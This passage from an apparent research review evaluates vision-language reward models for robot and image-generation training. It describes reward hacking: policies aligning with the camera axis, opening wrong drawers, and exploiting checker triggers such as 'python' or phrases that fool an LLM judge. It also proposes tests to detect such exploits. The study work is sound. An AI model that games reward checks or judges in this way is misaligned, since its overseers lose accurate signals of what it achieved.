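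The true-positive rates may also understate how often the reward model recognises success during training. The new instruction for the can requires the gripper to have let go and stopped moving. A demonstration clip that ends just after the can lands does not meet this requirement, but a policy in training has until the end of the episode to meet it and earn the reward.

The false-positive rates are probably underestimates. The rate of zero was measured on the same clips that the method used to choose the instruction, and all of those clips come from successful demonstrations. They show robots that haven't finished yet, but none that dropped the can beside the container or picked up the wrong object. The shortened videos in RoboReward's training data have the same limitation.

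Some of the instructions describe odd conditions. One for closing a box is to check whether the box has been lifted off the table and a green dot is visible, with no mention of the cover. The VLM may be misnaming what it sees, and Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording fits how it perceives the scene. Policies trained on three different instructions for this task reached similar success rates. But each instruction only has to match success on a few demonstrations, and a longer search from scratch might find a way to meet it without closing the box. Wording can matter for ordinary instructions too. According to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory when the instruction is paraphrased.

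Across four Meta-World tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success by up to 40% over the original ones. On a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, they raised success by 20% after about 100 episodes, and the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Why RoboReward failed in Meta-World

In the same Meta-World tests, policies trained on RoboReward's scores had no meaningful success, even though the model had the lowest error on its benchmark. On some tasks, a plain Qwen3-VL of the same size, asked only whether the robot had succeeded, produced better policies.

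Gumbsch and colleagues suspected that their conversion of the scores was the problem, so they tried two alternatives on two tasks. One used the raw scores from 1 to 5, and the other gave a reward of 1 for scores of 4 or 5 and 0 otherwise. Neither led to consistent success.

RoboReward may not transfer from real robot videos to simulated ones. Meta-World's images look very different from RoboReward's training data. The plain Qwen3-VL did somewhat better on the same images, so fine-tuning may have made the model more dependent on real footage. The correlation of 0.83 doesn't contradict this, because the reward models in that experiment were trained on data from the same simulator they were tested in.

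Giving rewards only at the end of the episode made learning harder, because they didn't show which of the policy's 100 steps had mattered. But every method in the comparison had this problem, including the true reward, which reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80%. The timing of the reward therefore can't explain why RoboReward did worse than the others, unless RoboReward's scores were also too noisy to learn from once per episode.

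The policy may also have found failures that RoboReward scores highly, which the drawer experiment makes plausible. On simulated pictures in that experiment, RoboReward's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.95 for successes, 0.95 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 over all episodes, 83% of which failed. The failures that achieved little therefore averaged about 0.72, nearly a 4 on the original scale, so many of them could have counted as successes with a threshold at 4.

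These explanations could both be true, since RoboReward may give such high scores because the images are unfamiliar. The published Meta-World results don't include RoboReward's scores for successes and failures, or show how its reward changed during training. If it gives similar scores to demonstrations and early failures, the policy had no useful signal to learn from. If it scores demonstrations higher than early failures but gives high scores to the trained policy's failures, the policy exploited the reward.

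### Precision and recall on the same failures

A reward model's precision depends heavily on which failures the policy produces. Robometer's own training recipe ends an episode when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, the estimate exceeded 0.6 on 73% of successes but on 89% of wrong-object failures. However, Liang and colleagues found in their own test on 100 real trajectories that Robometer detected failures better than RoboReward 4B, with an average F1 score of 0.81 against 0.74.

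Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, measured precision and recall for Robometer and an untuned Qwen3-VL, and also trained policies on both. The policies practised inside a video model that imagines what the robot's actions would lead to. The researchers used two versions of this video model. One had never seen the test tasks, and the other had seen one demonstration of each. The changes in success below are in percentage points:

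| LIBERO tasks and reward | Precision | Recall | Change in success, unseen tasks | Change in success, one demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New objects, Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% | −0.4 | +10.0 |
| New objects, Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% | +3.6 | +18.4 |
| New goals, Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% | +4.6 | +6.0 |
| New goals, Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% | +9.6 | +1.0 |

On tasks with new objects, the slightly more accurate reward trained the better policy both times. On tasks with new goals, Robometer was much less accurate than Qwen3-VL, but it trained the better policy in one video model and the worse policy in the other. Each result comes from 500 episodes, so differences of 5 points could partly be chance.

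Even so, Robometer's improvement of 9.6 points is hard to reconcile with its precision of 27.5%. A yes-or-no reward favours successes over failures only if its precision is higher than the share of attempts that succeed. The starting policy succeeded at 52% of these tasks. If the attempts in the static test succeeded about as often, Robometer accepted a larger share of failures than of successes, and training on it should have lowered the success rate. Most likely, Robometer made different errors on the imagined videos than on the static test's videos, which came from the real simulator.

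Imagined videos also add a source of false positives, since the video model can invent a success. Wang and colleagues replay the actions of every successful attempt with fresh random noise and discard the attempt if the VLM now judges it a failure. With Qwen3-VL as the reward, this check raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% with the video model that hadn't seen the tasks. The check catches successes that depend on the random noise, but if the VLM misjudges an outcome, it will probably do so both times.

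### Lining up with the camera

A policy can also exploit the camera view. In a 2025 course project at Stanford, students trained a simulated arm to move its gripper to a red target, using a reward from Gemma-3, a text-generating VLM. A single image shows little depth, so a gripper in front of or behind the target can appear to touch it.

Before training, the students checked how well the reward tracked the real distance to the target. The correlation between the reward and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper moved parallel to the image plane, but −0.2 when it moved towards or away from the camera. Consistent with this, more than 80% of the trained policy's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's axis, and the policy reached the target in only 7% of episodes.

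To remedy this, they showed the scene from the front in half of the training environments and from the side in the other half. A gripper that is too close to the front camera looks far from the target in the side view, so the trick no longer works in every environment. The corridor disappeared, success rose to 41%, and 95% of the attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target, where 0.05 counted as success. Relabelling instructions could not have achieved this, because the problem was the distance missing from the single picture, not the instruction.

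This evidence is weaker than that from the drawer experiments because it comes from a course project on one task with limited computing time. The project also leaves open whether a policy trained for longer would find positions that look right from both cameras.

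## How the three tests compare across the cases

In this table, arrows run from the unrepaired reward to the repaired one, and a dash marks a measure that the researchers didn't report.

| Repair | Static gain | Correlation or distance | True result of the policy | Did the earlier measures predict it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegCLIP's hard negatives | SugarCrepe 73.0% → 83.6% | – | – | – |
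| Baseline projection, humanoid | – | EPIC distance fell for kneeling | Unchanged or worse on three other poses | Unclear |
| Grammar score, captioning | – | – | CIDEr 11.2 → 71.0 | – |
| PAC-S++, captioning | FOIL 87.2% → 90.2% | With human ratings, 0.512 → 0.545 | CIDEr 1.1 → 36.3, still repetitive | Improvement yes, repetition no |
| Self-Cap, captioning | – | – | CIDEr 1.1 → 81.4 | – |
| TextNorm, image generation | AUROC 0.764 → 0.822 | – | Better match to prompts, worse image quality | Match yes, quality no |
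| Question about defects, image generation | Clean image higher in 46 → 161 of 202 pairs | – | Realism 0.41 → 0.56 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, games | Precision 70% to 98%, none given before tuning | – | Worse than no VLM reward in two of three games | No |
| BiMI, games | – | – | Minigrid 12.4 → 37.5, Crafter 9.4 → 8.0 | – |
| CLIP4MC, Minecraft | – | With target size, 0.62 → 0.81 | Hunting success 10.4% → 35.6% | Yes |
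| FuRL, robot arm | – | – | Success 54% → 76% | – |
| SAFT, simple control and robots | – | EPIC distance fell on all four tasks | Faster learning | Yes |
| RoboReward 8B | Error 0.892 → 0.665 | – | Beat Gemini's reward on a real robot, failed in Meta-World | Only on the real robot |
| Robometer's comparisons and failures | Ranking score 0.63 → 0.92 | With time, 0.96 → 0.98 | Faster learning, but the wrong drawer opened more often | Speed yes, wrong drawer no |
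| Rewritten instruction, can task | False positives 26.1% → 0%, balanced accuracy 87% → 84% | – | Success rose | Only by false positives |
| Returning other objects to their places | – | – | Change in wrong-drawer rate, +10.9 → +1.9 points | – |

Ten of these 16 repairs have both a measurement from before training and a policy result. The measurement predicted the full result in three cases and part of it in five. It was wrong for fine-tuned CLIP in games. In the remaining case, the humanoid study measured distance and policies on different poses. This record may be too favourable, because researchers are more likely to publish a repair that improved the policy.

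In several of the partial predictions, the static gain correctly indicated that the repaired reward would train a better policy than the original, but it did not show that this policy would still have a serious fault. For example, PAC-S++ agrees with human ratings better than CLIP does and trained a better captioner, but that captioner still repeated itself. A static gain is therefore better evidence for choosing between two rewards than for trusting either of them.

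Static tests also did better when their data resembled what the policy would do. RoboReward's low error on videos of real robots carried over to a real robot but not to Meta-World's simulated images. The test that correctly predicted wrong-object failures in all nine studies used episodes from the policy the researchers were about to train.

Weak optimization pressure also makes the tests more likely to agree. In *CLIP feature-based randomized control using images and text for multiple tasks* (2024), a controller used CLIP's features directly, without learning a policy. Fine-tuning CLIP raised both its accuracy at matching text to images and the controller's success rate. But a controller that doesn't learn has little opportunity to find and repeat CLIP's mistakes, so this agreement is weak evidence of what would happen with a trained policy.

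### What each test needs

| Test | Needs | Detected in these cases | Missed in these cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static accuracy | Labelled images, videos or captions | Rewards that confuse ordinary successes and failures | Repetitive captions, rewards for the wrong drawer |
| Correlation | True reward or human ratings for chosen states | A reward that couldn't judge distance from the camera | PAC-S++'s preference for repetitive captions |
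| Reward distance | The same, plus the environment's dynamics for DARD and STARC | SAFT's improvement | Mirage's false goal, under random coverage |
| Training a policy | A simulator or robot, and some way to judge outcomes | Failures that the policy found | Failures that it couldn't reach |

Computing a correlation or distance is much faster than training a policy, but it requires a true reward or a rating for every sampled state. People can judge a policy by watching a few hundred finished episodes. For a task without a written reward, such as kneeling, the policy test may need no more labels than computing the distance.

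The evidence on reward distances is especially limited because only two of the repairs come with a distance measurement. For CartPole and MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues also report that the CLIP reward correlated best with the true reward when they used projection. But policies succeeded in both tasks at most projection strengths, so the tasks were too easy to show whether a higher correlation helped.

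### Training a policy as a test

A fair test trains policies on the repaired and unrepaired rewards and keeps everything else the same. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used each of four VLMs as the reward in the same method for training an image generator, and the average score ranged from 57.2% to 66.6%. Each reward should get the same number of training steps and tuning attempts. Otherwise the repaired reward may do better only because the researchers spent more time on it.

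The scale of the scores also matters, because many algorithms add a bonus for exploration, and a reward whose scores vary half as much counts for half as much against that bonus. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling both rewards to the same average and standard deviation on a fixed set of states. In episodes of fixed length, rescaling doesn't change which policy is best for either reward.

One seed and one learning rate aren't enough, as *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed with a tiny language model that learned multiplication. The automatic checker accepted some wrong answers, and the paper compared two patches that removed the same number of these errors, so counting the remaining errors would not distinguish them. One patch removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted for every question. The other removed wrong answers that it accepted for only one question each.

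Over ten seeds, true accuracy was 98.7% after patching the shared error and 90.9% after patching the scattered errors. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 points to 38. The checker's own reward was at least 97.3% in all of these conditions, so someone monitoring only the reward would not have noticed the gap. In a related experiment, the final share of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds.

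Researchers should also vary the optimization pressure, either by training for longer or by changing the penalty for departing from the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards in three simulated environments, with nearly optimal results in all three. But in the glucose monitoring environment, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible when using the reward, but a test should include the longer run because this repair failed there.

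During training, researchers should record the proxy reward and the true return at the same checkpoints. Together they narrow down what happened:

| Proxy reward | True return | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises | The reward works so far, although one kind of failure may also be spreading |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Reward hacking, or partial progress that the true reward doesn't count |
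| Stalls | Stalls | Hard exploration, a noisy reward or a poor choice of settings |
| Stalls | Falls | Unstable training, or pressure from another part of the reward |

It's worth checking whether the proxy rose at all. *FewStepRL* (2026) describes image generators trained on an equal mixture of CLIP's score and two scores that model human preferences. In all five default runs with one family of algorithms, CLIP's score ended lower than it started, so bad images from those runs wouldn't have shown that the generators were exploiting CLIP. These algorithms compare images made for the same prompt, and CLIP's score had a standard deviation of only about 0.01 among those images. Three further runs that put more emphasis on CLIP raised its score.

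The comparison should use the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward, because a designer without the true reward would choose that one. Picking the checkpoint with the highest true return hides any later decline. The true returns at both checkpoints are useful, since the difference between them is how much return the designer loses by not having the true reward.

Researchers should then sort the failed episodes by proxy return and watch the highest-scoring ones. This can reveal a failure nobody had thought to label, such as an open upper drawer. They can add those episodes to the static test for the next version of the reward. Any human judges shouldn't know which reward was used to train the policy.

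### A new policy after each repair

A reward that changes during training can appear to work because the policy learned from a series of earlier versions. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this. They trained an agent while learning its reward from simulated human preferences, then froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

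On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers varied how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran ten reward-learning runs and trained five new agents on each resulting reward. As the original agent trained longer, its true return rose, but the new agents' true return fell. The researchers' explanation is that a well-trained agent supplies mostly examples of good behaviour, so the reward has little data on the bad behaviour that a new agent starts with.

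As McKinney and colleagues point out, someone who needs only the one trained policy can keep it and discard the reward. But a usable policy isn't good evidence that the reward is right. The same caution applies to FuRL, which changes its reward as the agent learns.

A new search can also find exploits that the repair didn't cover. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models. In one study, researchers found phrases that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. The training prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search still found phrases that worked on the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

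### Measuring what training changed

A policy may fail after reinforcement learning in the same ways it did before. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose two measures that compare the model before and after training. They trained VLMs to answer questions about images or refuse unsafe ones, and used a much larger VLM to judge the answers.

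The reward-oracle gap is the average change in judged quality:

$$\text{ROG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_{\text{after},i} - s_{\text{before},i}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score from 0 to 10 for the answer to question $i$. Despite its name, the measure doesn't include the proxy reward. A negative value means the answers got worse, and it indicates reward hacking only if the proxy reward rose. For a small model with a reward that checked only the form of the answer, the proxy reward rose during training and the gap reached −0.98.

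The largest model, trained with a reward that also compared keywords with a reference answer, had an average gap of +0.22, but 26.4% of its answers were worse than before. It helps to report that share as well, because an average can hide it.

The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of failures among the answers whose proxy reward went up:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{failure after training} \mid r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}}\big)$$

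In this study, a failure is an answer that the judge classifies as reward hacking. Suppose the reward rises on 40 of 100 questions, and 24 of the answers to those 40 are failures, as are 12 of the answers to the other 60. The newly rewarded failure rate is 60%, compared with 36% over all the answers. This is a warning sign because the gains in reward are concentrated on failures.

Yao and colleagues conclude from such a difference that training created new failures, but the two rates alone don't show this. If the original model had already failed on 20 of the 24 questions, training created only four of those failures and raised the reward for the other 20. To count new failures, researchers also have to judge the original model's answers.

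For a robot, researchers can run the starting policy and the trained policy from the same initial positions and compare the episodes in pairs. The judge should be as independent of the reward as possible. Yao and colleagues used a judge from the same model family as their policies, so the judge may share some of the policies' blind spots.

### When a policy finds nothing

A policy's failure to find an exploit is good evidence for a reward only if the policy searched well. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one experiment they cover, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. Accuracy was 85.6% without the error, but fell to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening "Certainly". A trigger that worked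 only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

These studies concern language models, but the same reasoning applies to a robot. Suppose the starting policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit in each episode, and training doesn't change that chance until the policy first finds it. The drawer experiments ran for 5,040 episodes, and a run of that length would miss the exploit about 60% of the time, though another policy might find it in the first hour.

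Researchers can make the search stronger without a bigger training budget. They can start some episodes in suspicious states, such as those where the gripper is between the camera and the target. In a simulator, they can also use a planner that looks ahead for high proxy rewards. They can also start from an earlier policy that found an exploit and see whether training on the repaired reward removes the behaviour.

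The opposite mistake is to blame the reward when an agent fails because the task is hard to learn. *Code as Reward* (2024) reports that on some tasks, agents learned nothing useful from the environment's own reward, which was correct but came too rarely. The agents solved these tasks when they were trained with a reward program written by a VLM, which gave rewards more often.

A successful demonstration helps separate the two explanations. Researchers can compare its discounted proxy return with that of the failed policy. The reward is wrong if the failure scores higher, but if the demonstration does, the policy missed a better solution, perhaps because the reward gave it too little guidance along the way. Researchers can also start training from a policy that already succeeds. If its success rate then falls while the proxy reward rises, the reward is pulling it away from the task.

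### The missing NegCLIP experiment

NegCLIP is the most widely studied repair in the table, but it has no policy result, because no published study appears to have trained one policy on a CLIP reward and another on the same reward with NegCLIP's weights.

The captioning experiments by Moratelli and colleagues come closest. They trained one reward on hand-made wrong captions, but only some of those captions had two words swapped, and they did not train a version on the same data without the wrong captions. Captioning also tests the choice of words rather than scenes. The repair in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* adds a separate grammar score, so it isn't a simple swap of weights either.

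A NegCLIP experiment has to separate the effect of wrong captions from the effect of extra training. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) tested how much of a prompt CLIP's text vector preserves. NegCLIP scored 16.3 points above CLIP on prompts where word order matters and 12.8 points above it on prompts where it doesn't, so most of the gain isn't specific to word order. Model size also has to stay fixed, because a larger CLIP model scored 20.7 points higher on prompts without spatial relations and 4 points higher on prompts with them.

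The two cubes would make a suitable task, with these five rewards:

| Reward | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | The unrepaired reward |
| The same model, tuned on NegCLIP's photos and correct captions only | Measures the effect of extra training |
| NegCLIP | Adds the effect of wrong captions |
| The same model, tuned on simulator pictures of both stacks with both captions | Shows whether a repair aimed at scenes can work |
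| True reward | Shows whether the robot can learn the task |

Peleg and colleagues' CLIC method would be a useful addition because its wrong captions can also swap other kinds of words, such as prepositions.

Half the runs would use the instruction "a red cube on a blue cube" and half the reverse. A robot that always builds the same stack would always succeed on one instruction and fail on the other, so the researchers should report the two results separately. Both stacks should be equally easy to build at first. A second version could make the wrong stack a few steps quicker to build, to test whether a small difference in score is enough.

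Before training, the researchers would score pictures of the right stack, the wrong stack, the cubes side by side, and one cube held in front of the other. They would compute the correlation and the EPIC distance from these pictures, collect each model's SugarCrepe score, and write down which reward each measure predicts will train the best policy. After training, they would compare the policies to see which prediction was right.

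Ten seeds for each instruction make 100 runs. If each run either learns the task or doesn't, 20 runs per reward are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in the share of runs that learn it. That should be enough to show whether NegCLIP turns a failing reward into a working one, but not whether it helps a little.

If NegCLIP does no better than the model tuned on correct captions, training on wrong captions didn't help the robot choose between scenes. This seems the most likely result because NegCLIP gained only 0.4 points on BISCOR-CTRL. If NegCLIP does better at first but success falls in longer runs, the repair works on ordinary scenes but fails under optimization pressure. If only the true reward succeeds, even tuning on the right pictures doesn't make CLIP's similarity score a usable reward for this task.
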